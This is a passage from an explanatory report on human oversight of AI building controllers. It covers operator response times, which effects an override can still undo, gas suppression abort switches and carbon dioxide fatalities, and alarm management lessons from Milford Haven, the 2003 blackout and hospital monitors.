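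In a second run of the laboratory test, Tradat and colleagues made matters worse by opening the doors of the enclosed aisle five minutes after the blower stopped. The servers then drew in warm air from the room, and the time to 32 °C fell from 46 minutes to 25. In one server model, air circulated backwards through an empty power-supply bay when the aisle was closed, and the built-in inlet sensor read up to 42 °C. With the doors open, it read no more than 32 °C. An operator watching that sensor could easily have thought that opening the doors helped, even though the processors were heating up faster.

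An earlier experiment, *Chip to Chiller Experimental Cooling Failure Analysis* (2016), had the opposite result. Its processors ran hotter in the closed aisle, consistent with the servers' internal sensors. Which action gives operators more time seems to depend on the servers and the room, so it is better to find out before a failure.

### How quickly do trained operators respond?

Some of the most detailed measurements come from nuclear control rooms. In *Criteria for Safety-Related Nuclear Power Plant Operator Actions*, Beare, Crowe and colleagues (1982) tested 24 teams of operators on ten faults in a full-scale simulator. They timed each response from the first cue, usually an alarm, to the team's first relevant action. The average response time ranged from 7 seconds for damaged fuel to about three minutes for a gradual loss of vacuum in the condenser. The time by which 95% of teams could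 be expected to act ranged from 22 seconds to nearly six and a half minutes.

The severity of the fault made no obvious difference to how quickly operators responded. A clear signal and a simple action mattered more. Operators took about a minute and a half on average to respond to an open relief valve, partly because they had to leave the main panel and read a temperature recorder on a back panel. In a building, the equivalent trip may be to a rooftop or another site.

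These times make operators look faster than they would be in ordinary work. The teams knew they were in a simulator and expected something to go wrong, and they had memorised the immediate actions for many alarms. Most teams had four people, and the clock stopped when the first of them acted. As Beare and colleagues point out, if each person has an even chance of being quicker than average, the chance that at least one of the four is quicker is 1 − (1/2)⁴, or about 94%. A lone engineer on a night shift doesn't have this advantage. The first action also came well before the plant had recovered. When a feedwater controller failed, teams first acted after 12 seconds on average, but eight teams were still too late to prevent an automatic shutdown of the reactor.

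Safety standards allow much more time. The 1994 edition of an American standard for nuclear plants gave a period for diagnosis and another for action, both depending on how often engineers expect the event. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2014), in *A Study of Time Response for Safety-Related Operator Actions*, set out the figures. The time for action is 1 + n, 3 + n or 5 + n minutes, where n is the number of separate manipulations. With one manipulation, the totals are:

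| Expected frequency of the event | Diagnosis | Action | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least once in 10 years | 5 min | 2 min | 7 min |
| Once in 10 to 100 years | 10 min | 4 min | 14 min |
| Less than once in 100 years | 20 min | 6 min | 26 min |

Even the shortest total, which doesn't include the time the plant takes to respond, is longer than the 6 minutes 40 seconds available in the illustrative data hall.

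Lee and colleagues say the figures come from simulator measurements and are set at a level that covers 95% of responses. But when regulators considered relying on the standard in 1995, an advisory committee objected that its technical basis was not available for review, according to a letter published by the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). According to the NRC's *Item B-17*, regulators had been looking for such a criterion since 1978 to decide which actions a plant must automate. Beare and colleagues had found no link between response time and the category of event, though they tested only three faults from the rarer categories. The current edition, the American Nuclear Society's *Time Response Criteria for Manual Actions at Nuclear Power Plants* (2019), covers methods for calculating and validating the time needed for manual actions.

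Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation expects automatic systems to keep a nuclear plant safe for about 30 minutes without human help, according to its 2024 guide for inspectors, *Early initiation of safety systems*. The 30 minutes start when the plant alerts the operator and cover detecting the problem, diagnosing it and planning a response. Carrying out the response takes additional time. The guide also identifies the last moment at which a safety system can start and still bring the plant to a safe condition. This is the operator's deadline, and it comes before the harm by however long the plant takes to respond.

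ONR acknowledges that the 30 minutes is a design principle and isn't based on measurements of how long people need. The premise is that operators are most likely to make mistakes just after an event begins, when they are stressed and face many alarms at once. For the same reason, ONR says that operators should be able to start a safety system during this period but not disable one that is working correctly, since a hurried override can itself be dangerous.

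ONR accepts shorter times where the task is simple. A crane driver who hears an alarm is already in control of the load, and the right action is always to stop. An engineer standing beside a noisy fan is in a similar position, but a contractor phoned at three in the morning about a rising water temperature may need longer than 30 minutes just to arrive.

International guidance suggests a minimum of 60 minutes, instead of 30, for actions out in the plant. ONR warns that even 60 may not be enough, because after the diagnosis someone has to pass on the instruction, travel and do the work. In the 2023 data-centre outage in Sydney, for instance, technicians had to go and restart chillers by hand.

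Copying a 30-minute rule from nuclear plants to office towers would make little sense, because the plants are more complex and their accidents are far worse. Even so, the 15 minutes assumed in the examples is a fairly demanding target. It is probably realistic for an on-site engineer with a clear alarm and a practised procedure, but optimistic for most buildings at night.

### Slow systems hide errors

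When a building warms slowly, an operator has more time to intervene but less evidence that something is wrong. In the office example, the temperature rises by only 1.1 K in the first hour, which a sunny morning could explain. By the time it reaches 27 °C and people complain, the bad command is four hours old. An AI controller that acts every five minutes has issued 48 more sets of commands by then, and an operator who checks only the latest ones will miss the one that caused the problem.

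The delay also depends on the command. In the trials with Trane, a change in water flow took effect within about five minutes, and the effects of the old setting faded just as quickly. But the plant could change the order in which the chillers switched on and off only every few weeks, and had to balance their running hours over a similar period, so an operator who judged such a change after one afternoon would learn very little. Luo and colleagues left this decision out of the AI's control because its timescale was so different from those of the other decisions.

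Cold water left in the pipes can make a cooling system seem to have recovered while its chiller is still off. In the main example from Lin and colleagues, the power fails and the room heats up quickly. After one minute, a generator restarts the fans and pumps, and the remaining cold water lowers the temperature. An operator who looked at the screen in the second minute might well have concluded that the danger was over. But as the water warms, the temperature climbs again, and it doesn't return to an acceptable level until about 17 minutes after the outage, five minutes after the chiller restarts. Engineered Systems' *The Heat Is On But the CRACs Are Off*, a trade article, describes the same effect in a dense server hall, where the air entering the servers passes 100 °F (38 °C) after 30 seconds without airflow. When the fans and pumps restart, the water in the pipes briefly provides full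 cooling.

Stored heat slows recovery. Lin and colleagues describe how walls and servers absorb heat during an outage and release it once the cooling returns. In the office example, suppose an operator restores the cooling at 27 °C and runs it at full power, and the plant has a third more capacity than it needs to hold 23 °C. The temperature then heads towards 19 °C with the same 10-hour time constant. Getting back to 23 °C takes 10 × ln(8/4), or about 7 hours, whereas the fault took only 4 hours to warm the office to 27 °C. With no spare capacity, the office would take about 14 hours to reach 24 °C and in theory would never quite get back to 23 °C.

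In a real office, the air cools much sooner than the walls and furniture. The thermostat may read 23 °C within the hour, but if an operator then returns the plant to normal, the room will warm up again.

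## Which effects can still be undone after the command is withdrawn?

Cancelling a command can have four results. It can prevent the effect, if nothing physical has happened yet. It can stop the effect from growing but leave what has already happened. It can allow repair, as when shutting a valve lets a plumber replace a burst pipe. Or it can change nothing. The same override can have any of these results, depending on when the operator makes it.

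Many commercial electricity tariffs charge for the highest average power a building draws in any 15-minute interval of the month, on top of the energy it uses, so an operator can reduce the charge for a spike only before the interval ends. Suppose a building's peak so far this month is 800 kW, and the utility charges $20 for each kilowatt of peak. At 2 pm, with the load at 800 kW, an AI controller starts extra chillers and the load jumps to 1,100 kW. An operator who stops them after five minutes brings the average for the interval down to (5 × 1,100 + 10 × 800) ÷ 15 = 900 kW, so the mistake costs $2,000 instead of $6,000. If the operator also cuts the load to 650 kW for the remaining ten minutes, the average is exactly 800 kW and there is no extra charge. Stopping the chillers after the interval ends at 2:15 still saves energy, but the $6,000 stays on the bill, and some tariffs carry the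 peak into later months as well.

The table applies the same reasoning to other effects. The entries follow from general engineering principles and don't describe particular incidents.

| Effect | An override prevents it until | A later override can | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overheated office | the room passes its limit | stop the warming, with recovery over hours | lost work, any heat illness |
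| Peak-demand charge | the metering interval ends | do nothing about that interval | the charge |
| Burst heating or cooling coil | the water in it freezes | thaw the coil, which starts the leak | split tubes, water damage |
| Compressor damage from rapid cycling | the repeated starts begin | stop further wear | the wear so far |
| Spoiled medicines | the stock has been too warm or too cold for too long | cool the store again | lost potency |
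| Air leaking from an isolation room | the room loses its negative pressure | stop further leakage | the exposure of anyone who breathed the air |
| Door locked at the wrong moment | someone needs to get out | let the person out | any harm suffered inside |
| Door released at the wrong moment | someone goes through | keep others out | the intruder inside |

An operator who sees freezing air entering an air handler should close the outside-air damper and open the heating valve to keep the water in the coil from freezing. If the water has already frozen and split the coil's tubes, ice may be plugging the split. The same two commands will then melt the ice and let water pour into the air handler, so the operator needs to shut off the water to the coil first.

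Compressors and medicines can look fine after the override even if they have been damaged. Each start heats a compressor's motor and can carry oil away from the parts that need it, so a machine that an AI controller has switched on and off all night may run normally in the morning and fail weeks later. Many vaccines must stay between 2 °C and 8 °C, and some lose their potency permanently if they freeze, often without any visible change. Once the cold store is back at 5 °C, staff need a record of how cold or warm it got, and for how long, to decide which stock to discard.

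In a hospital isolation room, an exhaust fan keeps the air pressure below that of the corridor, so that air flows in and not out. If the fan stops, contaminated air can drift into the corridor. Restarting it restores the inward flow, but the contamination already in the corridor disappears only as fresh air dilutes it. If the air mixes perfectly, the concentration after t hours is

C(t) = C0·e^(−nt),

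where C0 is the starting concentration and n is the number of air changes per hour. With six air changes an hour, removing 90% takes ln(10)/6 hours, or about 23 minutes. During that time the pressure gauge outside the isolation room reads normal while people in the corridor may still be breathing contaminated air.

### The abort switch on a gas suppression system

Some server rooms and electrical rooms have fire suppression systems that flood the room with gas, because water would damage the equipment. The release cannot be undone, so designers build these systems around a last point at which a person can intervene. The systems don't use AI, but few other building systems define that point so precisely.

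Unified Facilities Guide Specifications' *Clean Agent Fire Extinguishing Systems* (2026) sets out the sequence for US military buildings. Clean agents are extinguishing gases that leave no residue.

1. One smoke detector responds. An alarm tells people to leave the room, the doors close, and the building's fire alarm starts.
2. A second detector responds. A separate pre-discharge signal starts, the ventilation shuts down, the dampers close, and a countdown of at most 60 seconds begins. The abort switch becomes active.
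3. The countdown ends and the gas flows. Lights outside the room show that it has discharged.
4. After the gas has stayed in the room for the required time, firefighters can remove it with an exhaust fan, using a switch outside the room.

The abort switch is a spring-loaded "dead-man" switch that delays the discharge only while someone holds it down. Releasing it lets the countdown resume, so the override can't be left on and forgotten, as others in building automation can. The delay also gives people time to check whether there is a fire. Once the gas starts to flow, the switch has no effect.

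Even before discharge, the switch undoes only part of what has happened. The ventilation stopped when the second detector responded, and the sequence doesn't restart it while someone holds the switch. If the shutdown includes a server room's cooling units and the servers keep running, the room heats up. The illustrative data hall in the previous section reached its limit in 6 minutes 40 seconds, so an operator who held the switch for seven minutes while a colleague looked for smoke could prevent the discharge but overheat the servers. Designers can also cut power to the protected equipment when the second detector responds, which removes the source of heat but shuts down the servers.

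The specification also calls for a manual release station at each exit, and lets designers make it skip both the countdown and the abort switch. Skipping them is sensible if the person pulling the station has seen flames and everyone is out, but if someone pulls it by mistake, nobody has a chance to stop the release.

After a mistaken gas discharge, the room has to be ventilated and the cylinders recharged. The exhaust system must provide at least six air changes an hour, and during the warranty period the installer must be able to recharge the cylinders within 24 hours of being notified. Until then, a room without a reserve supply may have no gas protection against a real fire.

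### Why carbon dioxide is different

A person caught in a clean-agent discharge can usually walk out. The *Tentative Interim Amendment* (2026) to the US National Fire Protection Association's clean-agent standard requires a study to verify that people can leave within the permitted exposure time. In normally occupied rooms, designers may use concentrations that people can tolerate for less than five minutes only if an approved study of this kind supports them.

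Carbon dioxide is lethal at the concentrations used to suppress fires by flooding a room. *Carbon Dioxide as a Fire Suppressant*, a review by the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), gives the minimum design concentration as 34%. Above 17%, people lose control of their actions, fall unconscious and die within one minute of first breathing the gas. US workplace rules, as published by FindLaw, require this kind of gas system to reach its design concentration within 30 seconds. If the concentration rises steadily, it passes 17% after 15 seconds. By then it is also harder to leave because, as EPA notes, the discharge is loud and reduces visibility, and the gas causes confusion.

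Ventilation is too slow to save someone inside, so rescue is the only remedy. With six air changes an hour and perfect mixing, the formula used for the hospital corridor gives ln(2)/6 hours, or about 7 minutes, to bring the concentration down from 34% to 17%. EPA reports that people knocked unconscious by the gas can recover without permanent injury if rescuers remove them quickly and give artificial respiration, but the rescuers need breathing apparatus.

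Safety therefore depends mostly on the warning before discharge. The workplace rules require an alarm that gives people time to get out before a carbon dioxide system discharges. The insurer AXA XL considers a delay of 20 to 30 seconds adequate in many cases, though it also wants the gas released as promptly as possible. In a separate guide, AXA XL notes that since 2005 the NFPA's carbon dioxide standard has required pneumatic delays and alarms wherever a discharge could endanger life. These run on gas pressure, so they don't depend on a working control panel.

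It is less clear whether carbon dioxide systems should have an abort switch. An older US Navy specification from the Unified Facilities Guide Specifications called for a hold-down switch much like the one for clean agents. But *co2 abort switch*, a post on a building-code forum, quotes a clause in the NFPA standard that bans abort switches on these systems. A fire protection engineer cited in the post guesses that they are banned because two separate alarms already precede the discharge. Another plausible reason is that a person holding the switch down has to stay close to a room that is about to fill with lethal gas.

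Keeping the gas out while people are inside is safer than relying on a last-second switch. Unified Facilities Guide Specifications' *Carbon-Dioxide Fire-Extinguishing Systems* (2024) tells designers not to use carbon dioxide to flood normally occupied spaces. For other spaces, it calls for keyed inhibit switches and a manual lockout valve on each zone, with an indicator showing whether the valve is open. Workers can close the valve before entering, so they don't have to react within 30 seconds.

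### Who dies in carbon dioxide discharges?

The EPA searched government, military and private records and found 62 incidents in which carbon dioxide suppression systems killed 119 people and injured 152. Accidental exposure during maintenance or testing was the largest cause. Some of the workers were doing unrelated jobs. On one Navy ship, a man repairing an overhead light lost his footing and stepped on the activation valve.

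The review is more than 25 years old, and its records are incomplete. It left out discharges that hurt nobody, so its figures can't show how likely a discharge is to kill. It may also overstate the share of maintenance accidents, because deaths during real fires were harder to find. Records rarely show whether the fire or the gas was responsible. Even so, the pattern is a problem for anyone who relies on an abort switch, because a countdown that starts when two smoke detectors respond offers little protection if someone's boot hits a valve and releases the gas.

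More recent news reports describe similar accidents. At Los Angeles airport in October 2022, a suppression system malfunctioned while four contractors were in a utility room, and a pipefitter who had been mending a leak died 11 days later (Insurance Journal, 2022). In Tokyo, four workers died while replacing ceiling panels in a basement garage when the system automatically closed the shutters and began to discharge, according to Firefighter Close Calls' *unusual fire related deaths of 4 people*. At a building site in Seoul, a leak killed two workers and injured nine during insulation work, according to an early report, Asia Business Daily's *Leak of Fire Suppression Chemicals at Construction Site in Geumcheon-gu, Seoul*.

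OSHA's *Total Flooding Carbon Dioxide (CO2) Fire Extinguishing System*, a bulletin from the US workplace safety regulator, describes the death of an account administrator who was working late in a securities firm's vault. A guard looked through a small window, apparently didn't see the administrator, and locked the vault at 7:10 pm. The administrator apparently tried to phone for help without success. At about 7:35 pm, the administrator pulled a manual fire alarm inside the vault, which immediately released the carbon dioxide.

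An interlock allowed the system to discharge only when the vault door was shut. The employer explained that people were supposed to pull the alarm, walk out and close the door behind them. The design therefore relied on the vault being empty whenever the door was closed. There was no pre-discharge alarm, and no label warned that pulling the handle would release gas. Firefighters couldn't begin a rescue until an employee of the firm opened the door.

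Unlocking the door before 7:35 pm would have undone the guard's mistake, but a minute or two later it could only have let rescuers in. OSHA recommended rewiring the alarm handle so that it couldn't release the gas if the door was already shut, and suggested an intercom and a sign-in log so that guards would know who was inside.

### When the override does the harm

Aborting a discharge is dangerous if the fire is real. Fire engineers often assume that a growing fire's heat output rises with the square of time. On this assumption, heat output quadruples between one minute and two minutes after the fire starts, so holding the abort switch for that extra minute makes the fire much harder to extinguish. In draft text for its clean-agent standard, NFPA (2024) allows designers to omit the delay where a fast-growing fire would make waiting more dangerous, as in a store for flammable liquids. People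 then lose the chance to abort at the last moment, but they no longer need it because a supervised valve must lock out the gas whenever they are in the room.

Disabling a system after a false alarm can be dangerous. According to The Star's *Two workers in Singapore died after being hit by flying gas cylinders* (2025), a worker in Singapore removed a carbon dioxide cylinder in March 2025 from a newly installed suppression system that had triggered a false fire alarm. The cylinder flew off and killed him.

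Restarting hot equipment can turn a shutdown into an accident. If a boiler has run dry with the burner on, adding cold water can rupture the vessel because the water flashes into steam on the hot metal. The operator should shut off the burner and let the boiler cool rather than refill it right away. In a server hall, the danger is usually to the machines. If staff restart all the servers as soon as the chillers come back, the servers may add heat faster than the cooling system can remove it, and the hall overheats again.

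Ventilation is harder to judge because the safe position depends on the hazard. Switching off an isolation room's exhaust fan releases the air that the fan was keeping in. After a gas discharge, an operator who sees on the screen that the fans have stopped and restarts them may remove the gas before the fire is out, or push it into occupied rooms. Carbon dioxide is heavier than air and can collect in pits and basements. EPA lists two deliberate test discharges, one at a university's hazardous-waste store and one at a car-parts manufacturer, in which gas escaped into an adjacent area and harmed people there. It repeats the NFPA's advice that ventilation should disperse the gas, not merely move it elsewhere.

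A list of commands that an AI controller may issue alone should therefore describe each command's physical effects in each room and who could be exposed to them. The effects of switching off a fan are reversible in an empty office, where an hour of stale air does no harm. In an isolation room, they may become irreversible within minutes, even though the operator can switch the fan back on just as easily.

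## Do alarms reach someone who can act on them?

An operator has to learn that something is wrong before overriding the command that caused it, and in most buildings that depends on an alarm. IEC 62682, the international alarm standard for process plants, defines an alarm as a sound or visual signal of a malfunction, deviation or abnormal condition that requires a timely response. EEMUA 191, a widely used British guide, leaves out the response, according to *Alarm Management* (2021), a presentation by the automation company ABB. The IEC definition is more useful because it excludes messages such as "pump stopped" when the pump was supposed to stop.

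### How an alarm loses time

Suppose a chiller trips at 2:00 on a Sunday morning, and the chilled water warms from 7 °C by 0.3 °C a minute. It reaches the alarm limit of 10 °C at 2:10. The BAS waits another five minutes so that a brief spike doesn't wake anyone, then texts the on-call engineer, who is asleep. After 15 minutes without an acknowledgement, the software phones a second engineer. She answers at 2:32, logs in, and by 2:40 has worked out that someone must reset the chiller by hand. The drive takes 40 minutes and the chiller needs 12 minutes to start, so cooling returns at 3:32, about an hour and a half after the fault.

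The first 15 minutes resulted from a design choice. A lower limit or a shorter wait would have raised the alarm sooner but also woken people for harmless fluctuations. The next 17 minutes depended on how quickly the software contacted someone else when the first engineer didn't answer.

An alarm can also fail to reach someone who can act on it. A sensor stuck at a normal reading never triggers the alarm. A contractor may have left the alarm at a default priority that sends it to a log instead of a phone, or the phone number may belong to someone who has left the company. Acknowledging an alarm silences the sound but doesn't correct the fault, and colleagues who see the acknowledgement may assume someone is dealing with it. Operators can also shelve an alarm, which hides it temporarily.

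FMJ's *A New Approach*, an article by an executive at the building controls firm Albireo Energy, describes one attempt to prevent such losses. Engineers at a consumer products company selected 190 critical alarms for its laboratories and data centre. Software now contacts staff in a set order by phone, email and text, and requires someone to acknowledge each alarm. The article reports more than five years of stable operation but no response times. The *Building Automation Alarm Management Tool* from ASHE, the American society for hospital engineers, also has users define the risk, response and escalation for each type of alarm.

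Someone who receives an alarm may still not take the right action. HSE's *Control systems*, guidance from Britain's workplace safety regulator, assumes that operators in a well-designed system fail to act correctly about one time in ten. With exceptional care, the rate may fall to one in a hundred. These are planning figures for industrial plants, but they can be used to illustrate how failures at each stage add up. For example, if a sensor detects 95% of hazards, 98% of messages arrive and the recipient acts correctly 90% of the time, the whole chain works in about 84% of cases (0.95 × 0.98 × 0.90), and roughly one hazard in six gets no effective response.

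### How many alarms can one operator handle?

Process engineers judge an alarm system largely by how many new alarms reach each operator. EEMUA published its first targets in 1999, and the American standard ISA-18.2 and IEC 62682 later built on them. The table shows the main targets as summarised in *Lead Process Safety Metrics Alarm Rationalisation* (2021), by ABB and the IChemE Safety Centre. EEMUA has since revised its guide, in 2024, and BSI's *Management of alarm systems for the process industries* (2023) is the British version of the second edition of IEC 62682.

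| Measure for one operator | IEC 62682 and ISA-18.2 | EEMUA 191 |
|---|---|---|
| New alarms in normal running | about 1 in ten minutes | fewer than 1 in ten minutes |
| New alarms during an upset | no more than 10 in ten minutes | fewer than 10 in the first ten minutes |
| Alarms active for more than 24 hours | fewer than 5 | fewer than 10 |

An alarm flood begins when more than ten new alarms arrive in ten minutes and ends when the rate drops below five in ten minutes. IEC and ISA allow floods less than 1% of the time. A standing alarm stays on for as long as its condition lasts, and engineers call it stale after about a day. A nuisance alarm is an alarm that operators have come to expect and usually ignore. It may be accurate, like a low-flow alarm on a pump that is off for the winter. A false alarm reports a condition that doesn't exist. Some nuisance alarms chatter, switching on and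 off several times a minute because the reading hovers around the limit.

The Safety Centre bases the target of one alarm every ten minutes on the time an operator needs to assess the situation, correct it and see the process recover. If every alarm took that long, the operator would have no time for anything else, and because alarms arrive irregularly, a queue would form and keep growing. Yet *Alarm Management By the Numbers* (VanCamp, 2016) reports that the standards treat 12 alarms an hour, twice the target rate, as the most an operator can manage. The targets are sensible rules of thumb, but VanCamp, who worked for the control-system maker Emerson and sat on the ISA committee, says they rest largely on the practical experience of the companies involved and need more research on operators to validate them.

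An operator's average alarm rate can also be far lower than the rate during the worst periods. In VanCamp's example, an operator received an average of 16.5 alarms an hour, but 100.7 an hour during alarm floods and 7.9 an hour otherwise. These figures imply that floods took up about 9% of the time and produced more than half of the alarms. Chemical Engineering, the trade magazine that published his article, says elsewhere that operators may handle ten alarms in ten minutes for a short period, but only if the alarms are simple.

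Alarms have multiplied partly because they have become easy to add. Until the 1970s, ABB explains, each one took up space on a control panel and engineers had to justify it. Now they can add one with a mouse click. VanCamp also gives an example in which ten sources, out of many thousands, produced about 80% of the alarms. Repairing those ten would help operators more than asking them to be more vigilant.

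### Why a good detector can produce mostly false alarms

If hazards are rare, even an accurate detector will produce mostly false alarms. Suppose a real hazard is present in one check in 1,000. The detector catches 95% of hazards and raises a false alarm in 2% of safe checks. In a million checks there are 1,000 hazards, of which it detects 950. It also raises false alarms in 2% of the 999,000 safe checks, or 19,980 times. The probability that an alarm is real is therefore

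950 ÷ (950 + 19,980) = 4.5%.

An operator who answers every alarm finds a real hazard about once in 22 alarms (4.5%). Detecting every hazard would raise that share only to 4.8%, while cutting false alarms from 2% to 0.1% of checks when there is no hazard would raise it to 49%.

One way to cut false alarms is to require two sensors to agree, as the gas suppression systems in the previous section do before starting their countdown. If the sensors fail independently, both give a false alarm in only 0.04% of safe checks, and the share of real alarms rises to 69%. But both sensors detect only about 90% of hazards (0.95 × 0.95), so the system misses nearly twice as many as a single sensor would. Two sensors on the same faulty power supply would help much less, because they could fail together.

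### How people respond to unreliable alarms

In laboratory experiments, people respond more often to alarms that are more often right. In *Human probability matching behaviour in response to alarms of varying reliability*, Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995) interrupted participants' main task with alarms that were genuine 25%, 50% or 75% of the time. About 90% of participants roughly matched their response rate to the alarm's reliability. Most of the rest responded to nearly all the alarms or nearly none.

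Matching is a poor strategy when missing a real hazard could have serious consequences. If operators applied it to the alarm in the example, which is right 4.5% of the time, they would answer about one alarm in 22. Because they couldn't tell real alarms from false ones, they would miss most of the hazards the detector had caught. This estimate extrapolates well beyond the reliabilities tested in the experiment, and building engineers have more at stake than laboratory volunteers.

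Hospitals provide better field evidence because bedside monitors raise alarms all day and researchers can check what was happening. Drew, Harris and colleagues (2014), in *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices*, recorded every monitor alarm for 461 patients in five adult intensive care units over 31 days. The monitors produced more than 2.5 million alarms. Most were silent, but the audible ones averaged 187 per bed per day. The researchers examined 12,671 alarms that signaled abnormal heart rhythms and judged 89% of them false.

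That study counted alarms, while *Association between exposure to nonactionable physiologic monitor alarms and response time in a children's hospital* (Bonafide, Lin and colleagues, 2015) also timed nurses' responses, using 210 hours of video of 36 nurses. Of the alarms about patients' condition, 87% in intensive care and 99% on the ordinary ward needed no action. Nurses responded more slowly to patients whose monitors had produced more alarms that needed no action in the previous two hours.

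A larger study by the same group, *Video Analysis of Factors Associated With Response Time to Physiologic Monitor Alarms in a Children's Hospital* (Bonafide, Localio and colleagues, 2017), recorded 551 hours of care by 38 nurses on an ordinary ward. Only about one alarm in 200 needed action, and the typical response took 10.4 minutes. Unlike in the earlier study, the number of recent unnecessary alarms did not predict how quickly nurses responded, but their workload did. Nurses with a single patient took 3.5 minutes, compared with 10.6 minutes for the others, and responses slowed as the shift went on. Nurses responded to alarms for potentially lethal heart rhythms in 1.2 minutes.

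Both studies were observational, so sicker patients may explain some of the differences. But the second suggests that a slow response doesn't always mean nurses have become numb to alarms. They may have been busy with someone else and reasonably guessed that the alarm could wait.

### Too many alarms at Milford Haven

On 24 July 1994, an explosion and fires struck the Texaco refinery at Milford Haven in Wales, several hours after a lightning storm had disturbed the plant. Staff faced a large number of alarms in the five hours before the explosion, according to HSE's *Why is alarm management an issue?*. HSE's investigators counted 275 in the last 11 minutes, or one every 2.4 seconds, about 25 times the rate that marks the start of an alarm flood. The operators could hardly have read them all, let alone diagnosed the cause.

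HSE's *The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven* reports that a critical control valve was shut although the control system indicated that it was open. The displays also gave operators no adequate overview of the process, and staff tried to keep the unit running when they should have shut it down. Fewer alarms would have given them time to think, but wouldn't have corrected the false valve reading. ABB concludes that high-priority alarms must be rare for operators to give them proper attention. The usual target is about 5% high-priority alarms, 15% medium and 80% low.

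Refineries have had the standards since then, but VanCamp wrote in 2016 that poorly performing alarm systems still commonly peaked at more than 250 alarms in ten minutes.

### No alarms in the 2003 blackout

A silent alarm failure contributed to the blackout of 14 August 2003, which cut power to about 50 million people in the United States and Canada. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *August 14th Blackout* describes how the alarm software at FirstEnergy, an Ohio utility, stalled shortly after 2:14 pm. The rest of the control system kept collecting valid data, and the operators could have checked the displays by hand if they had known about the failure. But nothing warned them that the alarms had stopped, and they took the silence to mean that the grid was fine.

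At 2:41 the main alarm server failed, and its programs, including the stalled alarm program, moved automatically to a backup, which failed 13 minutes later. Both failures paged the utility's IT staff, who began work without telling the control room. They finished restarting the main server at 3:08. The alarm program was still frozen, but the diagnostics showed every process running. The staff believed they had fixed the server, and nobody asked the operators whether they were receiving alarms.

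Another clue was the paper charts in the control room, which drew flat lines because the computer feeding them had locked up. There is no sign that anyone noticed. At 2:32 a neighbouring utility phoned about a high-voltage line that had briefly disconnected, but FirstEnergy's operator had no alarm for it and dismissed the report as inaccurate or irrelevant.

Between 3:05 and 3:41, three major lines touched overgrown trees and shut down. An operator told IT staff about the missing alarms at 3:42, 88 minutes after the last valid alarm. They discussed a full restart, which later proved to be the only remedy, but rejected it because it would have left the operators with even less information while the grid was precarious. The uncontrolled collapse began at about 4:06.

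MISO, the regional grid coordinator, could have noticed the problem independently, but its staff missed the alarms it received about FirstEnergy's equipment. The alarms identified only a circuit breaker, so operators had to look up which line it belonged to. One of MISO's main analysis tools was also out of service for most of the afternoon. While fixing an error, an analyst had turned off the setting that ran the tool every five minutes and forgotten to turn it back on before going to lunch, the same mistake as leaving an override in place in a building.

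The alarm failure was only part of the reason for the blackout. *August 14, 2003, Blackout* (2004), by NERC, the body that oversees grid reliability, attributes the blackout to decisions and omissions by people and organisations, and explicitly rejects "the alarm processor failed" as an explanation. FirstEnergy had also let trees grow too tall and did not routinely study what would happen if it lost another line. But working alarms would have given its operators most of an hour to react after the first of the three lines failed.

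A building's alarms can fail in the same way when the alarm server freezes or the modem that sends text messages stops working. A daily test alarm sent all the way to the on-call phone would reveal the failure, as long as a separate system alerts someone when the test doesn't arrive. Checking only that the server is running, as FirstEnergy did, can miss these failures.

### Do buildings have too many alarms?

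The most specific figures for buildings come from *Preventing BMS Alarm Fatigue for Improved Efficiency* (2023), an article by CIM, which sells building analytics. Facility managers in its survey received an average of 12.5 alarms a day. Two-thirds received alarms from their building management system, but only one-third reacted to them. The article doesn't give the number of respondents or explain what counted as a reaction. FMJ repeats the results, so both sources rest on the same survey.

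The process industry considers one alarm every ten minutes, or 144 a day, acceptable for one operator, and 12.5 a day is less than a tenth of that. If volume alone caused alarm fatigue, in which people stop responding because they receive too many alarms, these managers should be coping easily.

But the comparison is misleading because a refinery operator sits at a console and can often respond from there, whereas a facility manager also deals with tenants, contractors and budgets, and may have to visit a plant room or another building. Handling 12.5 alarms a day would take about two hours at ten minutes each, but more than nine hours at 45 minutes each, including travel. The Safety Centre warns that its targets suit large process plants with central control rooms and that smaller sites may need different ones.

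The average also doesn't measure how close together alarms arrive. A power cut can trigger a dozen within a minute as fans, pumps and chillers stop. If a manager received the whole day's 12.5 alarms this way, they would count as a flood by the process industry's definition. Jim Sinopoli, a smart-buildings consultant, warns of such floods in *Don't Be Overly Alarmed by Alarm Management* (2016) and adds that switching alarms off makes a building's alarm rate look better than it is.

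Crowe and colleagues' data on air handlers provide a rough check that doesn't depend on CIM. At their average daily fault rate of 40%, a building with 20 air handlers would have about eight active alarms on an ordinary day if its BAS raised one for each fault. If those alarms persisted, they would exceed the IEC limit of fewer than five stale alarms, and operators could easily overlook a new alarm in a list that is never empty. But the 40% rate comes from software reports, which aren't the same as BAS alarms, and some may be false.

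People who work on buildings put much of the blame on poor alarms and a lack of time. A columnist in Engineered Systems reports that operators commonly dismiss most alarms as nuisances, believe the system has never worked properly, or say they have no time to investigate. He agrees that many systems have never worked properly, but warns that many of the alarms are legitimate and point to the defects. He traces the problem to construction, when designers treat alarms as a minor detail and leave the controls contractor to set them up. The building's staff then inherit the alarm limits and priorities the contractor chose.

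Unattended hours add a delay that better alarms can't remove. If a building is staffed for 50 of the 168 hours in a week, it is unattended about 70% of the time, so a fault that is equally likely at any time will usually begin when nobody is there. Even a staffed site may have too few people, as the Sydney data centre did in 2023. The current edition of EEMUA's *Alarm Systems* (2024) has a section on unoccupied and remote control rooms, which are closer to the situation in most buildings than a refinery console is.

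False alarms, competing duties and unattended hours probably explain missed building alarms better than the number of alarms does. The evidence is indirect, consisting of practitioners' opinions, one vendor's survey and a hospital study in which workload mattered more than recent alarms. A building owner could test this by recording, for a few months, when each alarm arrived, whether it was real, who received it and how long that person took to respond.

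### What does an AI filter throw away?

Some vendors promise that their AI products will sort alarms so that people see only the important ones. Honeywell's Forge Cognition is one such product, and CIM sells software that ranks faults using a library of rules. CIM says users mute fewer than 7.8% of its alerts, and concludes that over 92% are highly relevant and actionable. That doesn't follow, because users may ignore an alert without muting it. CIM also says that only 1% of its rules triggered an alert at one site, against 73% of a competitor's. The lower rate could mean fewer unimportant alerts or more missed faults, and CIM doesn't report how many faults its software missed.

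The number of alarms a filter removes is a poor measure of its quality. The table compares two hypothetical filters that each remove 90% of the 19,980 false alarms in the earlier example. One also suppresses 2% of the 950 real alarms, and the other suppresses 10%.

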